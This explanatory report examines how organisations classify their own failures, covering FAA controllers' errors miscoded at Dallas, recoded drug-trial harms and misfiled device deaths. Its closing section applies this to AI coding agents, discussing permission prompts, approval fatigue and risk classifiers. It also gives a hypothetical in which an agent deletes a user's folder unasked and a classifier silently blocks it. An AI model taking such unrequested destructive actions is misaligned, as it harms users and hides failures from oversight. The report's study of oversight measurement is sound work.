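Companies must report certain minor crashes of automated cars if they expect the damage to exceed $1,000, so a company avoiding reports might bunch its estimates just below that threshold. Suppose its internal log has 35 crashes estimated at $901 to $1,000 and five at $1,001 to $1,100, while the $100 bands on either side have about 20 each. Staff could produce this pattern honestly by rounding nearby estimates to $1,000. Comparing the estimates with repair bills would help distinguish the two explanations. Honest rounding should make some estimates too high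 and some too low, whereas a company avoiding the threshold would have many estimates just below it followed by much larger bills. NHTSA could ask for those records, but outsiders could not run the test because a crash that falls below the threshold may never enter the public data.

### How strong is the evidence?

There is only weak evidence that AI developers deliberately move events between codes to improve their published figures. Cruise admitted to a false report, but its offense was leaving information out. The accusations about easy test miles are anonymous and do not concern codes. Tesla's redactions prevent outsiders from checking its classifications, which is a reason for suspicion but not evidence that the classifications are wrong.

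NHTSA has found that companies miscoded driver-assistance systems as automated driving systems, and the reverse. The distinction affects what they must report, since a crash in which a vehicle needs towing but nobody is hurt can be reportable for an automated system but not for driver assistance. But the mistakes went both ways, which suggests confusion more than strategy, and NHTSA does not allege that anyone made them on purpose.

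There is much stronger evidence that definitions differ between companies and change within them. Apple has publicly described its switch in 2018, and Waymo has publicly described its use of simulation. Both companies gave reasons, and their figures could mislead even if neither intended to deceive anyone. The lack of a proven case of deliberate reclassification is only mildly reassuring, because the companies hold most of the records that would prove one.

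## How does aviation classify errors, and what happened when managers coded their own?

Government investigators have found aviation managers who deliberately moved failures to other codes, which nobody has shown happening at an AI developer. Managers at the air traffic control facility for Dallas/Fort Worth airport recorded 62 mistakes by their own controllers as pilots' mistakes or as no mistake at all. *Alleged Cover-up of Operational Errors at DFW TRACON* (2008), a report by the US Department of Transportation (DOT) Office of Inspector General, sets out the evidence. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which both regulates aviation and runs air traffic control, already had precise definitions and radar recordings, but whistleblowers still had to expose the problem twice.

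### Controller error, pilot deviation or no event

Controllers must keep planes a minimum distance apart, which near an airport is usually 3 miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. If two planes have neither, they have lost separation. At the time of the Dallas case, the FAA called this an *operational error* if a controller caused it and the planes kept less than 90% of the required distance. A *pilot deviation* meant that a pilot broke a federal regulation, for instance by climbing past the assigned altitude. One event could be both an operational error and a pilot deviation. An *operational deviation* occurred when a plane entered another controller's airspace without proper coordination, and a *non-event* was a suspected loss of separation that turned out not to have happened.

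Deciding who caused two planes to get too close takes judgment, unlike measuring the distance between them, and trained coders using HFACS often disagreed on judgments of this kind. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Process for Reporting and Investigating Operational Errors* (2009) explains that the facility where the event happened made the first decision about both distance and cause. At Dallas, the operations manager on duty investigated. If he thought there had been an error or a pilot deviation, he met with the quality assurance manager and one of the facility's two top managers, and they agreed on a code. If he thought it was a non-event, he and the quality assurance manager could close the case themselves. The top managers evaluated the quality assurance manager's performance and had an interest in a low error count.

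The code also determined whether an event entered the figures the FAA watched most closely. The agency rated operational errors by how close the planes came to each other and set goals for reducing the serious ones. It didn't rate pilot deviations in the air or set goals for reducing them, although auditors estimated that a third of those in 2007 would have counted as serious if controllers had caused them.

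### Dallas, the first time

In 2004, Anne Whiteman, a controller and later a supervisor at Dallas/Fort Worth, complained to the Office of Special Counsel, an independent federal agency that handles whistleblowers' disclosures. She alleged that managers were covering up operational errors and that her superiors had retaliated against her for saying so.

The DOT Office of Inspector General's *Alleged Cover-up of Operational Errors at DFW TRACON* (2005) confirmed the cover-up. Since about 1996, supervisors had investigated suspected errors by asking the controllers whether they had kept the planes apart, and had closed the case if they said yes. The facility had software that could replay the radar and radio recordings, but its manager had ordered in writing that "IN NO CASE shall [playback] data be used until an error is declared."

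Investigators replayed the recordings of 15 suspected errors that supervisors had dismissed in May and June 2004, and found that five were real. The facility had reported two errors from January 1 to June 24, 2004. On June 25 a new manager ordered staff to replay the recordings for every suspected error, and by the end of December they had reported 36 more, though nothing suggests that the controllers had suddenly got worse.

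### Dallas, the second time

The FAA promised two years of unannounced inspections, but its safety office made the last one in June 2005. After that, the office reviewed samples of radar data remotely and asked the facility to assess itself. The managers reported "100% compliance". In 2007 Whiteman and others came forward again. "They just manipulated how they hide things," she told The Dallas Morning News, according to AviationPros' *Agency*.

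This time the managers replayed the recordings but then chose the wrong code. Between November 2005 and July 2007 they misclassified 52 operational errors and 10 operational deviations, recording 39 as pilot deviations and 23 as non-events. Fifteen of the errors belonged in the two most serious categories. In one of the worst cases, which managers closed as a non-event, a controller never told the pilot of an arriving American Eagle flight to contact the tower. The tower controller did not see the plane and cleared a Boeing 757 to take off from a parallel runway, and the American Eagle pilot had to abandon the landing.

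Some of the methods were subtle. The airport had three radar sensors, whose measurements of the same event could differ by as much as 300 feet. Managers sometimes ignored the sensor the controller had been using and chose one that showed enough separation. In one case, a manager blamed a pilot for turning too slowly, but expert reviewers found that the controller had given the instruction too late for the pilot to keep the required distance.

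The investigating team included a former controller, a pilot, and specialists from an FAA oversight office outside the air traffic organization. They reviewed hundreds of hours of radar and voice recordings. They adjudicated the original codes but did not recode the events blind, because they knew those codes and were looking for wrong ones. They partly made up for this by checking other facilities too. From March to July 2007, 8 of the 32 pilot deviations reported at Dallas should have been classified as operational errors, compared with 14 of 533 at other approach control facilities. At the other facilities' rate, Dallas would have had about one, and the chance of eight or more is below one in 100,000. The comparison is slightly unfair to Dallas, since the team listened to only a sample of the other facilities' recordings.

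Two of the managers told investigators that they saw it as their job to find a way, within the rules, to avoid blaming the controller. Managers had also ignored FAA regional staff who told them that some of the supposed pilot deviations were obvious controller errors. Incompetence could also produce a high rate of mistakes, but the DOT Office of Inspector General concluded that there was "compelling evidence" of intent, though it could not establish a motive. It ruled out performance pay because raises depended on 30 national targets that one facility could hardly affect. The case suggests that people may miscode their own unit's failures without any financial reward.

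The false codes also shifted blame to pilots, at least three of whom received letters of warning or correction. FAA inspectors were supposed to check pilot deviations independently, but they had sometimes just accepted the facility's account.

The FAA removed the facility's manager and assistant manager, AVweb reported. It did not make a larger change until January 2012, when it moved investigations of lost separation from the facilities to three regional offices. This addressed the conflict of interest but left too few staff. The regional offices had 16 investigators for work that at least 300 people had previously done, mostly alongside other duties. Many facility managers also doubted that outsiders would know the local procedures well enough.

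Dallas seems to have been unusual. Auditors sampled 372 pilot deviations and other events at 13 randomly chosen facilities and found only three that managers should have coded as controller errors, so most managers were evidently coding their own facilities' events accurately. The auditors could not tell from this sample how many events had gone unrecorded, because approach control facilities had no automatic way to detect them.

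### Reports to NASA

The FAA had recognized decades earlier that people might not report their mistakes to an agency that could punish them. In December 1974, a TWA flight approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, hit a mountain after its crew misunderstood a clearance. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake there and narrowly missed the mountain, but only that airline's pilots heard about it. *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System, 2026) describes how the FAA then asked NASA, which does not regulate airlines or punish pilots, to run a confidential reporting system. The system opened in April 1976 and has received more than 2.3 million reports.

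According to the *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts, typically former pilots, controllers or mechanics, screen each report to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System within five working days. They combine reports of the same event, select some for detailed coding, and may phone the reporter. Other staff check the codes. NASA then removes everything that could identify the reporter and destroys the original report. If a person reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the FAA waives fines and license suspensions. The waiver does not apply if the violation involved a crime, an accident or evidence that the person was unfit to fly, or if the person had another violation in the previous five years.

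This arrangement takes the coding away from anyone with a record to protect and brings in events that no manager would have heard about. It does not produce a failure rate, because reporting is voluntary and nobody knows what share of events people report. Destroying the original reports protects the people who filed them but prevents outsiders from later recoding an event from the full account. NASA can only alert those with the power to fix a problem.

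Confidentiality limited how reports were checked in the FAA's own program for controllers, which began in 2008. According to the DOT Office of Inspector General's *Long Term Success of ATSAP Will Require Improvements in Oversight* (2012), about half of the events that controllers reported were missing from the FAA's official database. The committees reviewing the reports did not check them with the facilities because that would have exposed the controllers. The FAA had also revised its categories of cause twice, which made trends harder to identify.

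### Automatic detection

In 2003, only the FAA's 20 en route centers, which mainly handle planes at high altitude, had radar software that could detect a loss of separation whether or not anyone reported it. These centers controlled about a quarter of the traffic but reported 684 operational errors, while the other 504 facilities reported 501. The centers' error rate per flight was therefore about four times as high. It is more likely that the other facilities missed errors or left them out than that high-altitude controllers were four times as careless.

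The FAA later developed similar software for facilities near airports and at first used it only to audit two hours of radar data a month. The audits found no operational errors in the six months before headquarters stopped telling facilities in advance which data it would check, and ten in the three months afterward.

Software can largely determine whether planes came too close, but people still have to decide why it happened and which alerts to pursue. By 2013 the software was running at most facilities near airports, yet FAA staff investigated an alert only if the planes had kept less than 70% of the required distance. The agency estimated that reviewing all the alerts would add 600 to 900 reports a day. Facilities near airports also kept radar data for only 45 days, although inspectors had 90 days to finish checking pilot deviations.

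Senior officials can still reinterpret a definition after an event is detected. In August 2011, controllers in Charlotte cleared 157 takeoffs and landings while part of a disabled plane was inside the runway's protected area. The FAA first classified these as runway incursions, which count as operational errors when a controller causes them. It then reclassified all 157 as non-events, partly because senior officials judged that safety had not been compromised. As a result, the national error count for the year was almost unchanged instead of 9% higher, according to the DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Efforts To Track and Mitigate Air Traffic Losses of Separation* (2013).

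### More errors or more reporting?

Reported operational errors rose 53%, from 1,234 in fiscal year 2009 to 1,887 in fiscal year 2010. The FAA attributed most of the increase to better reporting, including through its new program for controllers. The DOT Office of Inspector General disagreed in part, because errors had also risen 39% at the en route centers, where software had been detecting them for years.

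Another part of the rise came from reclassification. Southern California's approach control had a waiver that let planes land side by side with less than the usual separation. In 2010 an FAA oversight office revoked the waiver as unsafe and reclassified 147 of these landings as operational errors. The facility's count rose from 33 to 189, almost entirely for this reason. The table therefore separates those landings from the rest, and its second row is calculated by subtraction.

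| | 2009 | 2010 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| En route centers, with automatic detection | 353 | 489 | +39% |
| All other facilities, without the reclassified landings | 881 | 1,251 | +42% |
| Reclassified landings in Southern California | 0 | 147 | |
| Total | 1,234 | 1,887 | +53% |

Recorded errors increased at nearly the same rate at facilities that depended on self-reporting as at those that didn't. If better self-reporting had caused most of the rise, they should have increased much faster at the facilities that depended on it. This suggests that controllers really were making more errors, and perhaps that the real increase was larger than the auditors claimed. The evidence isn't conclusive, since staff at the centers still had to classify each alert and may have become stricter. The FAA had also told facilities to be more rigorous about controllers who failed to correct a pilot's mistaken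 readback of an instruction, which could have raised the count everywhere.

The 2004 Dallas figures are a much clearer case of honest reporting making a record look worse. Reported errors rose from 2 in the first half of the year to 36 in the second because supervisors began to check. Anyone judging the facility by its error count would have preferred the first half. The FAA made roughly this mistake in August 2007, when it named Dallas the region's large approach facility of the year based partly on its number of operational errors. The agency already knew that investigators were looking into whether managers had hidden errors. The facility later lost the award, according to the U.S. Office of Special Counsel's *Special Counsel's Report Substantiates Cover-up of Operational Errors* (2008).

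### A separate board for accidents

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates serious accidents and can blame the FAA. On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* names the FAA's placement of a helicopter route close to a runway approach as part of the probable cause. If managers at the airport's control tower had coded the event, they might have listed only pilot or controller error.

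The NTSB's main limitation is that its biggest investigations come after people have died. The FAA can also choose not to follow its recommendations, and the NTSB lists the FAA's failure to carry out earlier ones among the contributing factors.

There had been many warnings near Reagan National, but the number depended on how they were counted. Price (2026) presented most of the figures below to the board in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*. The figure of about two a month is based on KBIA's (2025) report of 85 events over 39 months.

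| What counts as a close call | Average number |
|---|---|
| Someone reported a close call between an airplane and a helicopter | Just over 18 a year |
| A cockpit system told a pilot to take evasive action | 15 a month |
| Airplane and helicopter within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically | About 2 a month |
| Within 500 feet of each other | 5.6 a month |
| Within 1,000 feet of each other | 65.6 a month |
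| Within 1 nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically | 390 a month |

The FAA had no standard definition of a close encounter, and the board recommended that it create one, along with a public database. Seventeen years after the second Dallas investigation, Price also told the board that managers "often discouraged filing reports because it made the facility look bad", according to the Washington Examiner's *NTSB*.

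### How far the comparison with AI goes

An AI developer that codes its own agents' failures is in much the same position as the Dallas managers, but outsiders would find its codes harder to check. Investigators could recode the Dallas events because the 3-mile limit applied regardless of what the managers thought. There is no such limit for when an agent should have asked the bookkeeper before deleting a folder, so two coders might first have to agree on a standard. Developers could copy aviation by first recording something measurable, such as every time an agent deleted a file the user had not specified, and assigning the cause separately.

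FAA staff in Washington and Boston could also review the Dallas facility's radar data from their own offices, although they failed to notice the problem. A developer, by contrast, may hold the only complete record of what its agent did, so an outside audit would need independent logs.

Investigators at Dallas needed insiders to tell them where to look for the miscoded events, because records alone were not enough. In March 2007, four months before the second investigation began, FAA evaluators had examined the facility's process for reviewing incidents and called it "commendable". The insiders had a legal channel outside the FAA, but Whiteman still reported reprisals for using it. An engineer who doubts an AI company's codes would need at least as much protection, and would also need to know which events the company had left out.

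## How are harms in drug trials and device reports coded, and what did recoding find?

A drug company usually codes the harms in its own clinical trials, much as the Dallas managers coded their own controllers' errors. Trials leave detailed records, which outsiders have several times used to recode the harms. One team found more suicidal events in an antidepressant trial than the company had reported. A panel recoding 25 antidepressant trials for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cut the number of events coded as suicide attempts by more than half. Another group reviewed a diabetes drug, and its recoding barely changed the result.

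### From a patient's words to a table

Suppose a teenager in an antidepressant trial tells the trial doctor, "I keep thinking everyone would be better off without me." The doctor writes a short description on a form, such as "thoughts of suicide", rates its severity, and judges whether the drug caused it. A coder working for the sponsor, the company behind the trial, then matches the description to a standard term. The sponsor counts the terms in each treatment group and decides how to present them.

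Most coders now take their terms from the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities (MedDRA). *Harmonisation of large-scale, heterogeneous individual participant adverse event data from randomised trials* describes its five levels. The lowest has 77,248 terms, which resemble what people write on forms, and the highest has broad classes such as psychiatric disorders. Each lowest-level term belongs to only one "preferred term", which names a single symptom, sign or diagnosis, so choosing a lowest-level term also determines the preferred term.

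Coders of medical harms agree more often than accident investigators do. *Challenges in Coding Adverse Events in Clinical Trials*, a systematic review, found only one study that compared two coders. They chose different preferred terms for 12% of events, and experts rated 8% of the coding medically inaccurate. In *Validating a Framework for Coding Patient-Reported Health Information to the Medical Dictionary*, an expert reviewed the codes for 3,234 descriptions in patients' own words and approved 97% of them. Agreement was probably higher in this study because the reviewer was checking codes that someone else had already chosen. The study left out 95 descriptions that the reviewer could not assess. One was "hose hurts my ears", from a patient on oxygen, which the coder had entered as skin irritation.

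Most of these choices are easy, since a headache is a headache. The sponsor has more room for judgment in the steps around them.

| Step | Who usually decides | What they can choose |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Trial doctor | What to ask the patient and what to write down |
| Standard term | Sponsor's coder | The term, and sometimes the dictionary |
| Severity | Trial doctor | Mild, moderate or severe |
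| Cause | Trial doctor | Often a scale from "unrelated" to "related" |
| Published table | Sponsor and the paper's authors | How to group the terms, and which are too rare to list |

### Study 329 and "emotional lability"

In the 1990s SmithKline Beecham, now part of GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), tested its antidepressant paroxetine, sold as Paxil, on adolescents with major depression. The trial, known as Study 329, gave 93 of them paroxetine, 95 the older drug imipramine and 87 a placebo. A 2001 paper by Keller and colleagues concluded that paroxetine was safe and effective for this age group. In *Restoring Study 329* (2015), Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues re-examined the company's records and concluded that paroxetine was neither safe nor effective for these patients.

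The trial's protocol did not specify a coding dictionary. The company chose its own, which classed most suicidal thoughts and acts as "emotional lability", a term that ordinarily means rapid mood changes. Le Noury and colleagues recoded the doctors' descriptions with MedDRA, which has separate terms for suicidal thoughts and self-harm. They coded the descriptions before adding the drug names to their spreadsheets.

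| Patients with suicidal or self-injurious behavior | Paroxetine (93) | Imipramine (95) | Placebo (87) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 paper | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Company's own report | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| 2015 reanalysis | 11 | 4 | 2 |

The vague label accounts for only part of the increase. Le Noury and colleagues also counted events that happened while patients were coming off the drugs, including some that the company had assigned to a later phase of the trial. They acknowledge that other researchers could treat that period differently, or disagree about three of the cases, and reach different totals.

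In both the 2001 paper and the reanalysis, the rate on paroxetine was about five times the rate on placebo, although that ratio is very uncertain because it depends on one or two placebo patients. The imbalance was therefore already in the original paper's data, but the label "emotional lability" made it hard to recognize, because a doctor worried about suicide would not think to look there.

The 2001 paper also grouped psychiatric events with headaches and dizziness under "nervous system". That heading had 115 events on paroxetine and 65 on placebo, which does not look alarming. Without the headaches and dizziness, which are common whatever people take, the counts are 61 and 15.

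A cutoff hid other events, because the paper listed only those that affected at least 5% of patients. Le Noury and colleagues point out that a coder can push a common problem below such a limit by splitting it across several terms. Suppose 12 of the 93 patients on paroxetine became agitated, and the coder entered three each under "agitation", "anxiety", "nervousness" and "emotional lability". If nobody else had those codes, each would cover about 3% of patients and the table would omit all four, although 13% of the group had been agitated.

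The doctors' judgments about cause were even less reliable. Eleven patients on paroxetine had serious adverse events, compared with two on placebo, but the doctors attributed only one of the 11 to paroxetine. Another doctor, who knew that a suicidal patient was taking a placebo, called the event "definitely related to treatment" because the placebo had not helped. Trials have a comparison group so that nobody has to guess the cause of each event, and the difference between 11 and two is better evidence than any of these opinions.

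Doctors also recorded why patients left the trial, which is the closest thing in Study 329 to a reason code for an intervention. The company listed no patients as leaving because of suicidality during the main eight weeks. It listed six patients on paroxetine as leaving because of "intercurrent illness", an illness that arises during treatment. After Le Noury and colleagues replaced that phrase with specific reasons and made other corrections, the list showed that five patients on paroxetine, two on imipramine and one on placebo had left because of suicidality. They also found that doctors had withdrawn six placebo patients for "lack of efficacy" even though the patients' depression scores had improved enough to count as a response.

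The company's list of adverse events was incomplete, so recoding it would not have been enough. For 31 patients on paroxetine, the original forms contained 159 adverse events and the list had 136. GSK let the researchers read the forms, about 77,000 pages, but only through a remote system that showed one page at a time. They spent about 1,000 hours on the forms of 93 of the 275 patients, and at least 1,000 pages were missing from those forms.

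The team had conflicts of interest. David Healy, one of the two coders, had been an expert witness against GSK in cases about paroxetine, and lawyers suing the company had paid another author, Jon Jureidini, to analyze Study 329. The team did not measure how often the two coders agreed. Blind coding gave some protection against their own views, and the team published its worksheets so that others could dispute individual codes.

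GSK told the researchers that the 2001 paper reflected its authors' "honestly-held views". In 2012 the company had agreed to pay $3 billion to settle charges including an allegation that it had helped prepare and publish a misleading article about the trial, according to Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025). The journal attached a warning to the paper in September 2025, shortly after a lawyer sued to have it retracted. A judge has since dismissed the suit, according to Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’*.

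### Nine experts and 427 events

The FDA had noticed the same problem more than a decade before the reanalysis. While reviewing a trial of an antidepressant in children, its staff found apparently suicidal events coded as "emotional lability". They then looked at eight other trials and found mistakes in the opposite direction too. For example, a sponsor had recorded a patient who slapped herself in the face as attempting suicide. The agency decided it could not estimate the drugs' risk from these labels.

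According to the National Academies' *CNS Clinical Trials*, the FDA turned to researchers at Columbia University, who developed the eight-category Columbia Classification Algorithm of Suicide Assessment (C-CASA). To count as a suicide attempt, an act must involve self-injury and at least some intent to die. If the patient's intent was unclear, coders could infer it from an act that allowed no other explanation, such as a gunshot to the head, or from a combination of weaker clues, such as the number of pills taken and a history of earlier attempts.

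The drug companies first searched their records for word fragments such as "suic", "overdos" and "hang", and found 114 possibly suicidal events in 25 trials with 4,562 young patients. The Columbia researchers widened the search to all accidental injuries, overdoses and serious adverse events, which brought the total to 427. The wider search helped catch events the companies had missed, and it meant the coders could not assume that every case was suicidal.

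The FDA and the researchers removed the name of the drug, the company, the patient's diagnosis and treatment group, and every label that a doctor or sponsor had given the event. Nine outside experts on suicide then coded the events, with three working separately on each. All three chose the same category for 366 of the 427 events (86%), and they settled the rest by discussion. To test whether the scheme depended on these particular experts, four FDA reviewers who did not specialize in suicide recoded 15% of the events, with extra weight on the difficult ones. They matched the experts on 89% of these events, for a kappa of 0.84. The kappa for people sorting accident causes into the 19 HFACS categories was 0.67.

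The experts added 26 events to the possibly suicidal group, including one in which an 11-year-old had held a knife to his wrist and threatened to harm himself. The original label for that event was "exacerbation of major depressive disorder". They removed 12 others, mostly cases in which patients had hurt themselves without wanting to die. The largest change was in suicide attempts. If only each patient's most serious event is counted, the companies had recorded 78 attempts. The experts kept 33 of those and added one.

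The companies had therefore made their own drugs look worse on the most alarming measure, which is hard to explain as self-interest. They had no definition of a suicide attempt and seem to have applied the term to almost any self-harm. A reviewer could have accused them of hiding suicidality based on the 26 missed events alone, or of exaggerating it based on the attempts alone.

After the recoding, the FDA's estimate of the risk was lower and more precise. Across 24 trials, the odds of a suicidal event were still 2.22 times as high on the drugs as on placebo, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.40 to 3.60, according to a presentation by Leon (2008). No patient in the trials died by suicide. The FDA required a boxed warning, its most prominent kind, about suicidality in children and adolescents.

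The experts read event summaries that the companies had written, and recoding could not correct for events that the trials had not recorded. Patients on the drugs may also have had more side effects and seen their doctors more often, which would have given them more chances to mention suicidal thoughts. If so, part of the difference between the groups came from detection, as it did when only some air traffic facilities had software to detect lost separation.

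### When recoding changed little

A full review of a trial of GSK's diabetes drug rosiglitazone, sold as Avandia, mostly upheld the original result. The RECORD trial followed more than 4,400 patients for over five years to see whether the drug harmed the heart, and in 2009 it reported no overall increase in cardiovascular illness or death (Healio, 2013). Critics doubted this, partly because doctors and patients knew who was taking rosiglitazone. After an advisory committee discussed the trial in July 2010, the FDA required GSK to commission a new review of every death, heart attack and stroke, according to *Methodology of a reevaluation of cardiovascular* (Lopes, 2013).

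The Duke Clinical Research Institute did the reevaluation with funding from GSK. Staff searched the trial's database and forms for possible events of these kinds, including cases that had not led to a hospital stay. Two physicians who did not know the patient's treatment judged each case separately, and a committee decided when they disagreed. *Results of a reevaluation of cardiovascular outcomes in the RECORD trial* (Mahaffey, Hafley and colleagues, 2013) compares the new decisions with the original ones.

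The table gives the number of patients with each outcome. A hazard ratio compares how quickly events occurred in the two groups, and a ratio below 1 favors rosiglitazone.

| Outcome | Original: rosiglitazone / other drugs | Original hazard ratio | Review: rosiglitazone / other drugs | Review hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death from cardiovascular or unknown cause | 60 / 71 | 0.84 | 88 / 96 | 0.90 |
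| Heart attack | 64 / 56 | 1.14 | 68 / 60 | 1.13 |
| Stroke | 46 / 63 | 0.72 | 50 / 63 | 0.79 |
| Any of these | 154 / 165 | 0.93 | 181 / 188 | 0.95 |

The reviewing physicians at Duke and the original committee both judged the cause of 251 deaths, and they agreed on 79% of them. One common disagreement concerned patients with cancer who died after months without any record of their condition. The original committee tended to attribute these deaths to the cancer, while the Duke physicians called the cause unknown. The trial's rules counted unknown causes as cardiovascular, so the Duke physicians' judgments raised the number of cardiovascular deaths.

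That number rose by 40%, from 131 to 184, but the conclusion didn't change because the number rose in both groups. The coders' strictness hardly affected the comparison between the drugs, as long as it was the same for both groups. A disengagement rate or an AI agent's failure rate has no such comparison group, so stricter coding raises it directly.

The review ruled out fairly well that biased coding had produced the original committee's result, but it did not prove that rosiglitazone was safe for the heart. For heart attacks alone, the results were compatible with anything from a 20% reduction in risk to a 59% increase. The Duke physicians thought that 35% of the events had too little information for a confident decision, although excluding those made little difference to the overall result. They also had no way to find events that trial doctors, who knew which drug each patient was taking,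 might not have reported.

### Deaths filed as malfunctions

Once a medical device is on sale, the FDA relies largely on reports from manufacturers, hospitals and others to learn what goes wrong with it. Whoever files a report classifies it as a death, an injury, a malfunction or something else. They must choose "death" if a patient died and the device might have played a part, or if nobody knows why the patient died. Death is the only category in which the FDA routinely reviews every report.

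*Reporting of Death in US Food and Drug Administration Medical Device Adverse* (2021) describes a computer search of the agency's database for phrases, such as "patient expired", that suggested a patient had died. The search found 290,141 reports from the end of 1991 to April 2020, of which reporters had filed 151,145 as deaths. The researchers read samples of the rest and estimated that 23% of them, or about 31,552 reports, also described a death.

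This means that about 17% of all the deaths were in the wrong category. ICIJ, a consortium of investigative journalists, reported 23%, but that is the share of deaths among the reports filed under other headings. The true error rate may be slightly lower than 17%, since a reporter could properly choose another category if the device clearly had nothing to do with the death. But under the rule, reporters are supposed to choose "death" when in doubt, so there should be few such cases.

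Summaries can hide events more thoroughly than wrong categories can. For about two decades, the FDA let some manufacturers report certain known problems in periodic summaries that did not appear in its public database. In 2019, Kaiser Health News revealed that at least 1.1 million incidents had been reported this way since 2016, and the FDA ended the program that year. Researchers could look for misfiled deaths by reading the narratives in the public database, but these incidents had no public narrative. MassDevice's *Study Abbott Edwards may have mislabeled hundreds of patient deaths* quotes researchers who raised a similar concern about a registry of heart valve procedures, warning that the summaries it sends the FDA may "obscure important data".

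Reports about medical devices that use AI have the same problems. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) examined 943 reports filed between 2010 and 2023. Reporters had classified 91% of them as malfunctions, compared with 77% for other devices. Only two were in the death category. Both were about users of the same blood glucose monitor, and both indicated that the device had not been involved. These two probably didn't belong in the death category, which is the opposite error from the one in the 31,552.

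Many of the other AI reports concern a system that identifies microbes from patients' samples and sometimes names the wrong one. Such an error could be harmless or could lead a doctor to prescribe a useless antibiotic, and Babic and colleagues could not tell from the reports how serious the errors were. They also argue that "malfunction" does not describe how AI typically goes wrong. A model may work as designed and still perform badly on patients who differ from those in its training data. The word poses the same problem in California's new rule for self-driving cars.

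When a doctor notices an AI device's mistake in time, this database may have no record of it. Manufacturers have to report a malfunction that hurt nobody only if a recurrence would be likely to cause death or serious injury. The reports therefore can't show how often clinicians override these devices.

### Doctors who dismiss a computer's warning

Prescribing software records when doctors dismiss its warnings and which reasons they pick from the menu. This is probably the closest match in medicine to a person overruling an AI agent, except that the doctor decides first and the software then shows a warning.

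Doctors dismiss most of these warnings. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 drug interaction warnings in 2020. The software may give far too many warnings, or the doctors may be ignoring good advice, and someone has to examine the patients' records to find out which.

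Reviewers who did so reached very different results for different kinds of warning.

| Type of warning | Overrides reviewed | Appropriate | Inappropriate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug interactions, in primary care | 496 | 338 (68%) | 158 (32%) |
| Drugs and kidney function, in outpatients | 289 | 85 (29%) | 204 (71%) |

The first row comes from Slight and colleagues, discussed earlier. The inappropriate overrides they found put patients at risk of harms such as a sharp fall in blood pressure or serotonin syndrome, a potentially fatal drug reaction. The second row comes from *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*. Most of the appropriate overrides in that study involved patients whose kidney function had only temporarily fallen below the software's limit.

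A software company that counted every override as a false alarm would misclassify about a third of the overrides of interaction warnings and about 70% of the overrides of kidney warnings. Counting every override as a doctor's mistake would also misclassify many of them.

The kidney study also shows how much a few people can influence an override rate. Forty of the 584 prescribers who received kidney warnings accounted for almost half of the warnings, and they overrode about 90% of them. The others overrode about 70%. If those 40 people changed their habits or left, the overall rate could fall considerably even with the same software.

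The listed reasons did little to distinguish sound overrides from unsound ones. In Slight and colleagues' sample, doctors chose "will monitor as recommended" for 44% of overrides and "will adjust dose as recommended" for 17%. At the Saudi hospital, the shares were 33% and 27%. About 60% of the recorded reasons in both places were promises to follow the recommendation, which do not show whether the warning was right. A doctor who agrees with the warning and plans to act on it can choose the same reason as one who thinks it is a nuisance.

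## How do developers of AI agents classify human interventions?

Anthropic used an AI model to work out why people had interrupted its coding agent, based on records of the sessions. Doctors who dismiss a computer's warning, by contrast, have to pick a reason from a menu at the time. OpenAI also used a model to judge whether its agents had succeeded at research tasks. The figures either company publishes on how much its agents do alone can depend heavily on what is counted as human help.

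### Six ways to step in

The moment of a takeover is usually clear in a self-driving test car, which is either in autonomous mode or out of it, but an AI agent has no such switch. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) point out in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that even a capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. Developers and users choose how often an agent must check with its user, and that choice largely determines which kinds of intervention can happen.

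The table lists six ways a person might correct an agent, and the traces each would typically leave.

| What the person does | What the log usually contains | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses permission | The proposed action and the refusal | Whether the action was wrong or the person was being careful |
| Interrupts the agent | The time and the unfinished action | What the agent would have done next |
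| Rephrases the request | One more message | Whether the agent misunderstood or the person had a new idea |
| Undoes the result | A reversal, if the person used the agent's own tools | Whether the result was wrong or just unwanted |
| Finishes the job alone | The end of the session | Whether the person gave up or already had enough help |
| Repairs the result later | Usually nothing | Whether anything went wrong |

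The last two rows cause the most trouble because they can look like success. A frustrated user who closes the window and does the work by hand leaves much the same record as a satisfied one.

Permissions are easier to count, but the counts are still hard to interpret. By default, Claude Code asks users before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approve 93% of these requests. It also describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. An approval in the log is therefore weak evidence that a person thought the action was right.

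Developers now use other models for some of these approvals. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier checks whether an action is too risky to run. The coding tool Cursor has a similar classifier, which can open the files involved before it decides. When Cursor's classifier blocks an action, it sends the agent an explanation instead of prompting the user. If a classifier had stopped the agent from deleting "Invoices 2019", the bookkeeper might never have known, and a count of human interventions would have been one lower even though the agent had made the same choice.

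California's old rule for self-driving cars required companies to report failures that the car itself detected, which made up 272 of Google's 341 disengagements in 2015. An agent developer that counts only human interventions leaves out the equivalent failures, those the agent itself detects.

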